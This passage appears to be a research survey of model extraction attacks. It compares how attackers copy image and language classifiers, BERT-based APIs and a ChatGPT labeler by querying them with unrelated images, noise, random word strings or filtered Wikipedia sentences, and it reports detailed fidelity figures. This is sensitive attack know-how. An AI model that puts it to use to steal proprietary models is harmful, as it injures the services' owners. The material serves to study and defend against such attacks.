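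When Orekondy and colleagues returned only the top class instead of the probabilities, the copy of the Caltech256 model kept 76% to 84% of the accuracy it had reached with all the probabilities. Returning the top two probabilities raised this to 91%, and returning the top five raised it to 96%. Rounding all the probabilities to two decimal places reduced accuracy by only 1%.

Real photographs also activate the features that the victim uses. An image classifier combines edges, textures and shapes into larger patterns, and a picture of a parrot or even a dog contains many of the same elements as a picture of a sparrow. The victim's output for such a picture shows how it weighs those elements. This would explain why the results of random sampling hardly changed when Orekondy and colleagues varied how many of the victim's images and classes the combined pool contained.

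Shared pretraining makes the task easier still. Suppose that victim and substitute use the same fixed network to turn an image $x$ into a list of features $\phi(x)$, and that only the last layer is secret. The last layer has weights $w_k$ and a bias $b_k$ for each class $k$, and for any two classes $j$ and $k$

$$\ln\frac{p_k(x)}{p_j(x)} = (w_k-w_j)\cdot\phi(x) + (b_k-b_j)$$

This is the equation that Tramèr and colleagues solved for logistic regression, with features in place of raw inputs. A ResNet-34 computes 512 features, so in principle an attacker could recover the victim's behaviour completely from 513 suitable images, whatever they showed. Training the victims in *Knockoff Nets* also changed their earlier layers, so the equation holds only approximately for them. It still suggests why an attacker who starts from the same weights can learn so much from images unrelated to the victim's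 task.

Extraction can also work without probabilities or pretraining. Pal and colleagues gave their attacker only hard labels and trained both victims and substitutes from random starting weights. With 30,000 random ImageNet pictures, the substitutes reached 97.4% fidelity on handwritten digits, 71.6% on clothing, 76.8% on small colour photographs and 83.8% on traffic signs. These victims were simpler than those in *Knockoff Nets*, and the substitutes shared the victims' architecture, but the results still show how much natural images contribute by themselves.

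### Noise images as a comparison

Pal and colleagues tested whether an attacker could send noise instead of public images by training the same substitutes on 100,000 images of uniform noise and on 100,000 ImageNet pictures.

| Queries | Digits | Clothing | Photographs | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 98.8% | 84.2% | 81.6% | 91.4% |
| Uniform noise | about 20% | 17.6% | 10.6% | 45.5% |

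Noise images reportedly fail as queries because a few labels dominate the victim model's outputs. If the victim labels nearly every noise image a frog, the substitute is trained on very few examples of anything else. ImageNet pictures vary more in the features the victim uses to classify images, so they receive a wider range of labels.

Roberts and colleagues had much more success with noise. In their main experiment, they sent 600,000 images of random black and white pixels to small classifiers of 28-by-28-pixel images, and varied the share of white pixels from 1% to 91%. The copies reached the following task accuracy:

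| Victim's task | Victim | Copy from noise |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.0% | 95.9% |
| Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 94.8% | 81.2% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 92.2% | 75.3% |
| Letters in many typefaces (notMNIST) | 88.6% | 10.5% |

Several differences could account for the gap between the two studies. Roberts and colleagues' attacker received probabilities and sent six times as many queries, and their victims had fewer layers. Their training also gave extra weight to rare labels such as "sneaker", which the victim assigned to only 12 of the 600,000 noise images. The kind of noise matters too, since uniform noise had failed for Roberts and colleagues as well.

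A dominant label does not easily explain why random pixels failed on letters. The letter victim spread its labels more evenly than the other victims did and assigned even its rarest letter 3,950 times, yet the copy labeled nearly everything "e". Varied labels are evidently not enough. The images must also have something in common with real letters, and random pixels may not.

The dominant label also seems to depend on the particular network and noise. The label "6" dominated in Pal and colleagues' digit experiment but was the rarest in Roberts and colleagues', with 198 of 600,000 images.

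### "Real Threat or Boogeyman?"

In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models: Real Threat or Boogeyman?* (2019), Atli, Szyller and colleagues first repeated the attack under its original assumptions. They used 100,000 random ImageNet images as queries and added victim models that classified traffic signs and small photographs (CIFAR-10).

| Victim | Victim's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
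| Caltech256 | 74.6% | 72.2% | 97% |
| CUBS200 | 77.2% | 70.9% | 91% |
| Diabetic5 | 71.1% | 53.5% | 75% |
| Traffic signs | 98.1% | 94.8% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.6% | 88.2% | 93% |

The basic result therefore held up, with Diabetic5 again the weakest case. Atli and colleagues then weakened the assumptions one at a time.

The first experiment replaced the pretrained victims for signs and photographs with smaller networks trained from scratch, while the attacker still used a pretrained ResNet-34. The copy of the sign classifier now reached 54.5% accuracy against the victim's 91.5%, and the copy of the photograph classifier 61.4% against 84.5%. Switching the attacker's network to VGG-16, also pretrained, made little difference. When both sides used pretrained networks of different designs, the copies kept 92% and 87% of the victim's accuracy, so a difference in architecture alone does not explain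 the drop.

Pal and colleagues' results show that unrelated images can be used to copy a victim trained from scratch. Their sign classifier started from random weights, and their attacker received only hard labels, yet the substitute trained on 100,000 ImageNet pictures reached 91.4% fidelity. Fidelity on signs never fell below 80%, even when the substitute had more or fewer layers than the victim. The main difference from the other study is that their substitutes started from random weights too. A mismatch between a pretrained substitute and a victim trained from scratch may therefore hinder extraction more than the lack of pretraining itself. The two studies also prepared their images differently, so this comparison is not conclusive.

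Next, Atli and colleagues reduced the output to the top class. The table shows the accuracy of the copies.

| Victim | Classes | With probabilities | Top class only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 256 | 68.5% | 41.9% |
| CUBS200 | 200 | 54.8% | 18.0% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 92.4% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 71.1% | 53.6% |
| Diabetic5 | 5 | 59.3% | 54.7% |

Atli and colleagues conclude that hard labels do the most harm when there are many classes, because each probability list then contains more information to lose. The largest losses fit this pattern, but CIFAR-10 does not. It has only ten classes and lost 17.5 points, which they describe as low, while the sign classifier has 43 classes and lost less than one point. The loss on Caltech256 was also larger than Orekondy and colleagues had found. Some copies were much less accurate than in the first experiment even with full probabilities,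 so the comparison between the two columns is more reliable than the individual figures.

*Copycat CNN* copied its victim models using only hard labels, but those models had at most nine classes and the attacker made 3.42 million queries. For a classifier of 200 bird species and an ordinary query budget, access to the victim's output probabilities seems to matter a great deal.

Finally, Atli and colleagues deliberately used a poor pool, querying the other four victims with the retina scans of Diabetic5. The copies reached between 3.9% and 41.9% accuracy. Retina scans are real images, but they look much alike, so they activate only a narrow range of features. Orekondy and colleagues had suggested that any large and diverse set of images would do, and this experiment shows that the diversity is essential.

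Even with ImageNet queries, the CIFAR-10 victim rarely labelled an image "deer" or "horse", and the copy's accuracy fell furthest below the victim's on these classes. On horses, the victim was 96% accurate and the copy 79%, compared with 97% and 95% on cars.

Another drawback of unrelated queries is that the victim's owner can recognize them. Atli and colleagues trained a filter to separate ImageNet pictures from ordinary inputs. For the sign and retina classifiers, it caught 99% of the attacker's queries and flagged only 1% of ordinary inputs. For the Caltech256 classifier, whose ordinary inputs look like ImageNet pictures, it caught only 63% of the attacker's queries and flagged 44% of ordinary inputs.

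They conclude that the threat is real, but mainly from attackers who know what a service does. They argue that such attackers can usually find suitable unlabelled images, which make a better copy and look like normal use. The original attacker, who knows nothing about the task, is a useful test case but not the most likely attacker.

### Later tests of the same assumptions

Experiments from 2025 help explain why a mismatch in pretraining matters. Oliynyk and colleagues attacked three CIFAR-10 classifiers, two trained from scratch and one pretrained, using hard labels and up to 45,000 queries. They varied how closely the queries resembled the victim's own data, but did not test unrelated pools. With real images of the same ten categories from another dataset, a pretrained substitute reached 87.8% and 89.6% fidelity to the victims trained from scratch and 91.8% to the pretrained one. A mismatch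 therefore lowered fidelity by only a few points when the images suited the task.

A substitute trained from scratch matched all three victims about equally well (90% to 91%) when it used the victims' own training images. With artificial images that resembled the task less closely, it reached 68% against the victims trained from scratch but 51% against the pretrained one. These results suggest that mismatched pretraining does more harm the further the queries are from the victim's usual inputs.

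*StolenLoRA* (2025) offers a reason. It studies victims that adapt a large pretrained network with a small set of extra weights. It trained a substitute on the victim's own training data but with a different pretrained network, then compared the two models' outputs on the victim's test images and on a general collection of web images. The outputs diverged on the web images, probably because the pretrained networks differed. A victim's output on an unrelated image therefore reflects its pretraining as well as its task. Unless the attacker starts from the same pretrained network, the substitute has to learn the effects of that pretraining too, from queries that do little to improve its accuracy on the task.

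*Examining the Threat Landscape* (Raj and Varma, 2025) tested stronger pretraining directly, using 5,000 random ImageNet images and hard labels. The substitute was ViT-L/16, a large network pretrained on 14 million images. In the main experiment, the victims were pretrained networks with only the last layer trained on the task, which is close to the situation in the equation above. The table shows the fidelity of the copies.

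| Victim's network | CIFAR-10 | Caltech-256 | Indoor-67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 73.2% | 46.2% | 40.2% |
| ViT-L/16 | 94.3% | 62.9% | 60.5% |

Raj and Varma conclude that building a classifier on a powerful public network makes it easier to steal, because the attacker can start from the same network. This is plausible, but the ResNet-18 victims were also much less accurate (80.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 97.6% for the ViT-L/16 victim). Accuracy matters because a copy learns a victim's correct answers more easily than its errors. In Oliynyk and colleagues' experiments, copies trained on the victim's own images reproduced at least 95% of its correct answers but 21% to 51% of its errors.

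A second experiment by Raj and Varma allows a fairer comparison, because training all the layers of the victims made the ResNets about as accurate on CIFAR-10 as the newer networks. The copies then reached 91% to 94% fidelity to both types, so the difference in the first experiment came largely from the weakness of the ResNet victims. On indoor scenes, where the newer networks were still more accurate, some of the gap remained, with fidelity of 41% to 49% for ResNets and 54% to 56% for the newer networks.

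Their results also weaken Atli and colleagues' finding about hard labels. The copy of the strongest Caltech-256 victim reached 62.8% accuracy with 5,000 hard labels, compared with 41.9% for Atli and colleagues' hard-label copy. The victims differed, but better public networks seem to make up for some of the information missing from hard labels.

Victims that share a pretrained network with the attacker can still differ in how easy they are to copy. *Gecko* (2026), a system that uses a public pretrained network to speed up private computation, includes a test in the style of *Knockoff Nets*. The researchers used ImageNet pictures and full probabilities to attack two classifiers of everyday objects, one built the usual way and one built with Gecko. Both victims and the attacker used the same pretrained design. The copy of the Gecko classifier was less accurate at every query budget tested,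 although the Gecko classifier itself was slightly more accurate than the other victim (95.5% against 94.5%). The researchers do not claim that Gecko prevents extraction.

For medical images, researchers have tended to avoid unrelated image pools. In *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*, Raj, Swaika and colleagues (2025) considered ImageNet too different from medical images to be suitable. To copy a gallbladder cancer classifier, they used 5,000 frames from public ultrasound videos and the victim's hard labels. A ResNet-50 substitute trained on randomly chosen frames agreed with the victim on 71.3% of test images. Selecting the frames more carefully, and also training on frames never sent to the victim, raised this to 80.3%.

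The victim's accuracy was 90.2%, so even closely related images left a large gap at this query budget. Raj and colleagues did not run the same attack with ImageNet, so Diabetic5 is the main evidence on unrelated queries to a medical classifier. The Diabetic5 copies kept 75% to 82% of the victim's accuracy, but the attacker made at least twelve times as many queries and saw the victim's full probabilities.

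## From 2019: querying language classifiers with random words

Most methods for altering images, or for searching along a line between two inputs, do not carry over directly to text. They need intermediate values, such as a pixel made one tenth brighter, and no word lies one tenth of the way from "dull" to "gripping". In 2019 researchers found that random strings of words were enough to copy several language classifiers, provided the substitute model had already learned a great deal about language. These strings are the textual equivalent of the noise images that had mostly failed against deep image classifiers.

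### Why gradients are hard to use on text

A language network turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. The attacker can calculate how the substitute's output responds to each of these numbers, just as with pixels. Suppose "good" has the embedding (1.0, 0.2) and the closest other word, "fine", has (0.4, 0.6). Moving "good" by 0.1 in each number gives (0.9, 0.3), which doesn't match any word. Because the victim accepts only text, the attacker must either round back to "good", which changes nothing, or jump to "fine", which is about five times as far as intended. A gradient describes the effect of small changes and can be inaccurate for a jump that large.

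Some algorithms use gradients to choose between whole substitutions instead. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, tried one called HotFlip in their first experiments, with limited success. Pal and colleagues left out their boundary-based selection method when they attacked text classifiers because they found it hard to adapt. A more recent workaround is to convert a whole sentence into numbers, alter those and decode the result into a new sentence. *Label Forensics* (2025) does this to work out what a classifier's labels mean, though not to copy the classifier.

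Random words need no gradients, but early results with them were poor. Pal and colleagues copied small convolutional networks using either 100,000 random-word queries or 89,000 Wikipedia sentences. On long film reviews, the random-word copy had a fidelity of 53.2%, barely better than guessing between two classes, while the Wikipedia copy reached 86.4%. The gap was wider for news topics (35.5% against 90.1%) and question types (21.6% against 77.8%). Random words did reasonably well only on single sentences from film reviews, with a fidelity above 70%.

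### The RANDOM and WIKI generators

Krishna and colleagues attacked models built on BERT, a network that Google trained to predict hidden words in a large body of unlabelled text and then released to the public. A company that wants a sentiment classifier can add one small layer to BERT and train the whole network briefly on labelled reviews. This is called fine-tuning. The attacker can download the same public BERT and fine-tune it on the victim's answers. In the main experiments, the victim and the attacker both used BERT-large, the 24-layer version, and the victims returned probabilities on the classification tasks.

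The researchers chose four tasks. In SST2, the model classifies a sentence from a film review as positive or negative. In MNLI, it receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In SQuAD, it receives a paragraph and a question and picks out the words in the paragraph that answer the question. BoolQ has the same inputs as SQuAD, but the answer is yes or no.

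Two generators produced the queries, both using WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The RANDOM generator picks a realistic length and fills it with randomly chosen words. It draws evenly from the 10,000 most common words for SST2 and MNLI, and draws words in proportion to how often they appear in Wikipedia for SQuAD and BoolQ. The WIKI generator starts from real sentences or paragraphs. For SST2 and MNLI, it also replaces rare words with random common ones, which often leaves the queries slightly garbled.

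Tasks with two-part inputs needed an extra rule. For MNLI, the attacker makes the hypothesis by copying the premise and replacing three of its words at random. For SQuAD, the attacker makes a question by taking 5 to 15 words from the paragraph, putting a word such as "What" or "Where" in front and adding a question mark. BoolQ questions begin with words such as "is" or "does" and have no question mark. WIKI queries therefore pair real paragraphs with nonsense questions.

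In the examples below, the first three queries come from RANDOM. The last comes from WIKI and accompanied a real paragraph about shopping malls.

| Task | Sample query | Victim's answer |
|---|---|---|
| SST2 | "cent 1977, preparation (120 remote Program finance add broader protection" | Negative (76.54%) |
| MNLI | Premise: "Mike zone fights Woods Second State known, defined come"; hypothesis: "Mike zone released, Woods Second HMS males defined come" | Contradiction (99.89%) |
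| SQuAD | "How workforce. Stop who new of Jordan et Wood, displayed the?" | "Alumni terrestrial the of of roads Kashyap" |
| BoolQ | "are in from opening in in mall stores abington" | No (99.48%) |

### Accuracy and fidelity at equal budgets

In the first comparison, the attacker made exactly as many queries as the victim had training examples. SQuAD answers can be partly right, so the researchers scored them with F1, which measures the overlap between two answers. If $P$ is the share of the given answer's words that are correct and $R$ is the share of the correct answer's words that it includes, then

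$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the correct answer is "Ottoman forces" and the model answers only "Ottoman", $P$ is 1 and $R$ is 0.5. The score is then 0.67, or 67 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. The table lists each copy's accuracy on real test inputs, then its fidelity.

| Task | Queries | Victim's accuracy | RANDOM copy | WIKI copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 67,349 | 93.1% | 90.1% / 92.8% | 91.4% / 94.9% |
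| MNLI | 392,702 | 85.8% | 76.3% / 80.4% | 77.8% / 82.2% |
| SQuAD | 87,599 | 90.6 F1 | 79.1 / 78.1 F1 | 86.1 / 86.6 F1 |
| BoolQ | 9,427 | 76.1% | Training failed | 66.8% / 72.5% |

The SST2 copy classified film reviews almost as accurately as the victim, although it wasn't trained on any. At Google's prices, its queries would have cost about $62, and those for MNLI about $388. Hiding the probabilities hardly protected the victims. When they returned only the top label, the WIKI copies lost 0.1 to 0.8 points of accuracy on the three classification tasks. The bird classifier in Atli and colleagues' experiments lost far more, but it had 200 classes, while these tasks have two or three.

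BoolQ was the exception. The RANDOM copy failed to learn the task at all, and the WIKI copy reached 66.8% accuracy, only 4.7 points above the 62.1% scored by always giving the more common answer. The victim's gain over that baseline was three times as large. Krishna and colleagues suggest that a yes or no may carry too little information about such a complex task, or that the victim was too inaccurate to train a good copy. With 50 times as many WIKI queries, at an estimated cost of $516, accuracy rose to 72.7% and fidelity to 84.7%.

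### How the results change with the budget

The next table gives accuracy at different query budgets, written as multiples of the size of the victim's training set. The rows for real data give BERT's accuracy when trained on that share of the correctly labelled training examples.

| Task and training data | 0.1× | 0.2× | 1× | 2× | 5× | 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, real data | 90.4 | 92.1 | 93.1 | – | – | – |
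| SST2, RANDOM | 75.9 | 87.5 | 90.1 | 90.5 | 90.4 | 90.1 |
| SST2, WIKI | 89.6 | 90.6 | 91.4 | 91.6 | 91.2 | 91.4 |
| MNLI, real data | 81.9 | 83.1 | 85.8 | – | – | – |
| MNLI, RANDOM | 59.1 | 70.6 | 76.3 | 77.5 | 78.5 | 77.6 |
| MNLI, WIKI | 68.0 | 71.6 | 77.8 | 78.9 | 79.7 | 79.3 |
| SQuAD (F1), real data | 84.1 | 86.6 | 90.6 | – | – | – |
| SQuAD (F1), RANDOM | 60.6 | 68.5 | 79.1 | 81.9 | 84.8 | 85.8 |
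| SQuAD (F1), WIKI | 72.4 | 79.6 | 86.1 | 87.4 | 88.4 | 89.4 |
| BoolQ, real data | 63.3 | 64.6 | 76.1 | – | – | – |
| BoolQ, WIKI | 62.1 | 63.1 | 66.8 | 67.6 | 69.8 | 70.3 |

WIKI is ahead of RANDOM at every query budget, but its lead varies a lot. On SST2, it is almost 14 points ahead with 6,735 queries and only about one point ahead with 67,349. Real sentences therefore help an attacker much more when the query budget is small.

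On SQuAD, a copy trained on 876,000 nonsense queries scored 85.8 F1. BERT needs between 8,800 and 17,500 real questions to reach that score, so a real question with its correct answer was about as useful as 50 to 100 nonsense ones. On MNLI, both kinds of copy stopped improving below 80% accuracy, while a model trained on a tenth of the real data reached 81.9%.

### Word order matters less than the relation between the parts

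Krishna and colleagues also tried other ways of building queries for MNLI. When they paired two unrelated Wikipedia sentences, the copy reached only 52.0% accuracy, compared with 76.3% for the RANDOM pairs, which were nonsense but differed in only three words. The victim nearly always labelled the unrelated sentences as neutral or contradictory. When the hypothesis was the premise with its words shuffled, the victim usually answered that the premise implied the hypothesis, and the copy reached 56.1%. Changing a few words produced a balanced mix of all three labels.

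Attacks that sent noise to image classifiers had also suffered when a few labels dominated. For text, an attacker who understands the form of the task can avoid this problem with a simple rule, though this requires a little more knowledge than the phrase "random words" suggests.

The choice of words also mattered. On SQuAD, with paragraphs of the same length, drawing words at their natural frequency gave 80.7 F1, compared with 72.6 for drawing them evenly from the whole vocabulary. Leaving out the question word and question mark lowered the RANDOM copy from 79.1 to 71.0 F1. Starting a question with "Where" presumably makes the victim model more likely to answer with a place, even if the rest of the question is meaningless.

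### What the victims' answers to nonsense contain

The copies matched the victim better on real questions than on new nonsense queries like those they had trained on. On SQuAD, the WIKI copy's fidelity was 86.6 F1 on real questions but 59.2 on new WIKI queries. For the RANDOM copy, the figures were 78.1 and 50.5. Image attacks had often shown the opposite pattern, with copies that matched the victim on random noise but failed on real pictures. A language copy can therefore be useful even if it reproduces the victim's behaviour on nonsense badly.

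To find out why, the researchers trained five SQuAD victims on the same data, changing only the random seed. All five scored between 90 and 90.5 F1. They then measured how closely the five models' answers matched each other on different kinds of question:

| Questions | Average agreement between victims |
|---|---|
| SQuAD training set | 96.9 F1 |
| SQuAD test questions | 90.4 F1 |
| WIKI | 53.0 F1 |
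| RANDOM | 41.2 F1 |

Two networks that are equally good at the task will therefore often answer the same nonsense query differently. When the researchers trained copies only on queries to which the five victims gave similar answers, the copies did much better than those trained on the same number of random or low-agreement queries, especially when the query sets were small. An answer that all five victims give probably reflects something they learned from the real questions, while an answer that only one gives may be an accident of its training.

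Krishna and Papernot (2020), in *How to steal modern NLP systems with gibberish?*, suggest that the high-agreement queries are closer to real data. They also point out that an attacker can't normally select queries this way, because it requires several versions of the victim and a large set of answers to filter. A single victim's confidence is a poor substitute for agreement, since in the examples above the victims gave two of their answers to nonsense with over 99% confidence.

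To check whether the high-agreement questions made some sense to people, the researchers took twenty questions from each generator that all five victims had answered identically, along with twenty real SQuAD questions. Three people answered each set. They matched the victims' answer exactly on 23% of the WIKI questions and 22% of the RANDOM ones, but gave the correct answer to 77% of the real questions. Several said they had looked for names in the paragraph near words that also appeared in the question, which explains some of the victims' answers but not most of them. People also disagreed with each other, and on the RANDOM questions two of them gave the same answer only 20% of the time on average.

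### Pretraining as the condition

Almost all of the copies' knowledge of English came from pretraining. Krishna and colleagues tested its importance by repeating the SQuAD attack with QANet, a smaller network with 1.3 million parameters that starts from random weights. They also tried giving QANet ready-made word embeddings, and tested XLNet, a stronger pretrained network than BERT. The victim was BERT-large in every case. The first column of results shows how well each network performs when trained on real questions with correct answers.

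| Substitute | Real data | WIKI | RANDOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet-large | 92.8 F1 | 89.2 F1 | 80.9 F1 |
| BERT-large | 90.6 F1 | 86.1 F1 | 79.1 F1 |
| QANet with word embeddings | 79.6 F1 | 58.9 F1 | 55.9 F1 |
| QANet from scratch | 70.6 F1 | 54.0 F1 | 43.2 F1 |

Switching from real data to RANDOM queries lowered BERT's score by 11.5 points and QANet's by 27.4. QANet differs from BERT in size and design as well as in pretraining, so the gap has more than one cause. But QANet can clearly learn to answer questions when the questions are real. Adding only word embeddings, which contain information about individual words but not about sentences, raised its score on RANDOM by almost 13 points.

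Using a strong network mattered more than matching the victim's. Against a victim built on BERT-base, the 12-layer version, a BERT-large substitute did better than a BERT-base one (84.2 against 83.0 F1 on SQuAD with WIKI queries). Pretraining can also explain why Pal and colleagues' random words worked so badly, since their networks had never learned how words fit together.

Better public models have since made nonsense queries more effective. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2020), in *The Thieves on Sesame Street are Polyglots*, repeated the MNLI attack using RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, for both the victim and the copy. The copy reached 84.3% accuracy against the victim's 90.6%, although the attacker received only hard labels. It kept 93% of the victim's accuracy, compared with 89% for the BERT copy. They also copied an English-only victim using a model pretrained on about 100 languages.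 This copy scored 77.0% in English, 71.5% in French and 60.9% in Swahili, compared with about 33% for guessing in any of them. The attacker had sent only English nonsense, so the knowledge of French and Swahili came from pretraining.

The random words still have to come from a suitable source. When Keskar and colleagues drew them from scientific papers about COVID-19, accuracy fell from 78.6% to chance. Krishna and colleagues had seen much smaller effects from less drastic changes. Drawing words from MNLI itself rather than from all of WikiText-103 raised accuracy from 74.6% to 78.1%.

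After the attack, Keskar and colleagues also fine-tuned the multilingual copy on real MNLI pairs with correct labels. Using 5% of the training set, about 19,600 pairs, raised its accuracy in English from 77.0% to 86.2%. They didn't train a model on those pairs alone, so it is unclear how much the nonsense queries still contributed. In Krishna and colleagues' experiments, a modest share of real labelled data had by itself outperformed any number of MNLI queries.

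### Random words are not like random pixels

Unlike a single pixel, a single word has meaning, so a random string of words is closer to a collage of pieces of photographs than to random pixels. Krishna and Papernot suggest that attackers targeting image models might do better with random patches of natural images than with random pixels.

Keskar and colleagues took 1,000 real sentence pairs and 1,000 nonsense pairs, and measured the distance from each pair's RoBERTa embedding to that of the nearest real training example. The two sets of distances overlapped, and they concluded that real and fake pairs are hard to tell apart from the embeddings alone. That conclusion is too strong, because Krishna and colleagues trained a classifier on the MNLI victim's own final-layer embeddings, and it separated real inputs from RANDOM ones 99.1% of the time. Nonsense may lie about as close to the real examples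 as other real text does, but in a direction that a classifier can recognize. The victim's answers to nonsense can still be informative about real text if the nonsense activates enough of the same features.

This changes the lesson many people drew from the 1992 digit experiment. People could not answer RANDOM questions reliably either, yet the victim's answers to them were useful training data. QANet's results show that such answers are useful only if the substitute can connect what it learns from nonsense with real text. A pretrained network already represents "terrible" and "dreadful" in similar ways. If the victim calls a meaningless string negative because it contains "terrible", training on that answer probably also changes how the substitute judges a real review that contains "dreadful". A network trained from scratch has to learn each of these connections from the queries.

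### A victim that can refuse nonsense

The attack depends on the victim treating nonsense as an ordinary question. In SQuAD 2.0, a later version of the dataset, about a third of the questions have no answer in the paragraph, and a model has to recognize them. When Krishna and colleagues repeated the attack on a victim trained on SQuAD 2.0, it marked 97.2% of RANDOM questions and 78.6% of WIKI questions as unanswerable.

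| Model | F1 on answerable questions | F1 on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | 82.1 | 80.4 |
| WIKI copy | 67.6 | 64.3 |
| RANDOM copy | 26.6 | 48.8 |

The victim returned an actual answer to only 28 of every 1,000 RANDOM queries, compared with 214 of every 1,000 WIKI queries. The RANDOM copy mostly learned to predict that a question has no answer. Like the "I don't know" replies in Angluin and colleagues' theory, these no-answer replies reveal little about how the victim answers real questions. But they show the attacker which queries were wasted, and Krishna and colleagues note that an attacker could discard most of those before training. The attacker would still have to send many more queries with RANDOM than with WIKI to get the same number of actual answers.

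### Choosing relevant text

Most later work on text classifiers has tried to find better real sentences rather than improve random word sequences. Pal and colleagues had already tried this in 2019, using the partly trained substitute to select queries from their Wikipedia sentences. With 30,000 queries, the better of their two selection methods improved fidelity over random choice by 1.6 to 11.4 points, depending on the task.

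*MeaeQ* (Dai, Lv and colleagues, 2023) used far fewer queries, about 100 to 1,000, and hard labels. The researchers tried random words and reported that they did not work well, but gave no figures. Random Wikipedia sentences were also a problem because, when sent to an online hate speech detector, they received one label up to 30 times as often as the other. At that ratio, 191 queries would include about six examples of the rarer class.

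Their method first searches WikiText-103 for sentences related to the task. It keeps a sentence if a public network trained on MNLI assigns at least a 95% probability that the sentence implies a short description such as "This is a movie review." The attacker needs to know what the service does, but needs no examples. The sentences that pass often come from articles about films and quote or summarize critics.

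Many of these sentences are similar, so the second step groups them by their embeddings. An attacker who can send 200 queries makes 200 groups and sends the sentence closest to the centre of each.

The table compares the method with random Wikipedia sentences and with Pal and colleagues' uncertainty strategy, which picks as queries the sentences on which the substitute's predictions are least certain. Victims and substitutes were BERT-base networks, and the figures are average fidelity over ten runs.

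| Victim's task | Queries | Random sentences | Most uncertain | MeaeQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 191 | 45.2% | 53.2% | 75.8% |
| Hate speech | 574 | 47.7% | 78.7% | 81.0% |
| Review sentences (SST2) | 201 | 67.8% | 74.1% | 82.5% |
| Review sentences (SST2) | 536 | 78.6% | 82.8% | 86.5% |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 120 | 53.4% | 56.3% | 65.3% |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 320 | 63.2% | 72.6% | 79.9% |
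| News topics | 360 | 75.9% | 76.3% | 81.9% |
| News topics | 960 | 82.3% | 84.0% | 85.3% |

Relevance matters most when there are few queries. On hate speech, MeaeQ's lead over the uncertainty strategy shrank from 22.6 points to 2.3 as the budget tripled. The substitute's uncertainty is a poor guide to which sentences are useful until it has learned something about the task, but a description of the task is available from the start. Grouping also becomes less useful as the budget grows, because the attacker eventually sends almost every relevant sentence. Dai and colleagues attribute the small gains on news to Wikipedia's resemblance to news articles.

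They also compared random sentences from different sources against the IMDB victim. With 320 queries, Wikipedia sentences gave 63.2% fidelity, SST2 review sentences 76.5% and the victim's own training reviews 84.7%. MeaeQ's filtered Wikipedia sentences gave 79.9%, slightly better than the random SST2 sentences. With 120 queries, however, MeaeQ gave 65.3% and the random SST2 sentences 70.8%.

The method also worked against ChatGPT, which the researchers instructed to label sentences as hateful or not. With about 1,530 queries, a RoBERTa-large copy matched ChatGPT's labels on 85.4% of test sentences, compared with 59.8% for a copy trained on random sentences. Both figures are the best of ten runs, so typical results would be lower.

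Karmakar and Basu (2023), in *Marich*, start from the substitute's uncertainty and refine it in three steps. They measure uncertainty by entropy:

$$H(x) = -\sum_k p_k(x)\ln p_k(x)$$

Here $p_k(x)$ is the substitute's probability for class $k$. With two classes, a prediction of 50% for each has an entropy of 0.69, and a prediction of 99% for one has an entropy of 0.06. The attacker picks a varied subset of the candidates with the highest entropy, then sends those most similar to earlier queries on which the substitute still disagrees with the victim. The last step directs new queries toward known mistakes, including any mistakes the substitute makes confidently, which an attacker selecting by entropy alone would miss.

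They tested the method on a BERT classifier of BBC News articles, drawing queries from AG News, another news collection. The victim's accuracy was 98.65%. With 1,070 queries and hard labels, the copy reached 87.01%, compared with 76.41% for the best rival selection method. Dai and colleagues object that querying a news classifier with a news dataset assumes knowledge of the victim's data that an outside attacker would lack. The objection is technically fair, but an attacker who knows that a service classifies news can easily find news articles. MeaeQ's written description uses the same knowledge.

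For most purposes, random words are no longer competitive. Dai and colleagues' SST2 copy reached 84.8% accuracy with 536 selected sentences and hard labels, while Krishna and colleagues' RANDOM copy needed more than 6,735 queries to reach that level, even with a larger network and full probabilities. With tens of thousands of queries, random words come close to Wikipedia on simple tasks, but Wikipedia sentences are just as easy to obtain. Random words would be useful mainly to an attacker who could find no usable text in the victim's language or format.

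*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026), which proposes a defence for current language models, still lists the random-word attack among the work that established the threat. But Liu and colleagues compared six attacks on language models in October 2026, and none of them uses random words.

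## From 2019: computed queries that recover a network's weights

Attackers who train a substitute to imitate a deep network usually do best with queries that resemble real inputs. From 2019, some researchers instead calculated the network's weights directly, as Tramèr and colleagues had done for logistic regression. These attacks need no real data, and their queries can look like random noise. However, they require very precise outputs or an enormous number of queries, and they have worked only on fairly small networks.

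### Functional equivalence and the limits of training

Besides task accuracy and fidelity, Jagielski and colleagues distinguished a third, stricter goal. Functional equivalence requires the copy to match the victim on every possible input:

$$s(x) = v(x) \quad \text{for all } x$$

Such a copy has perfect fidelity and perfect uniform agreement, and any adversarial example that fools it also fools the victim. Its weights can still differ from the victim's. In the networks these attacks target, doubling a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights changes no output, and neither does reordering the units. Queries therefore can't reveal which of these versions the victim uses.

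Ordinary training rarely gets this far, partly because it is random. The repeated copies of the clothing classifier agreed on only about 93% of test images. Jagielski and colleagues then gave the attacker the victim's own random seeds, so the only remaining randomness came from small variations in the graphics processor's arithmetic. Fidelity still peaked at 93.7% on test images and 65.7% on uniformly random ones.

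Jagielski and colleagues concluded that a trained copy could not exceed roughly this level of fidelity, even with the victim's exact training set. But the limit depends on the task and on what the service returns. Pal and colleagues' copy of a digit classifier reached 98.8% fidelity. In a preliminary test on the same clothing data, Jagielski and colleagues themselves raised fidelity from 95% to 96.5% by also training the copy to match the victim's gradients.

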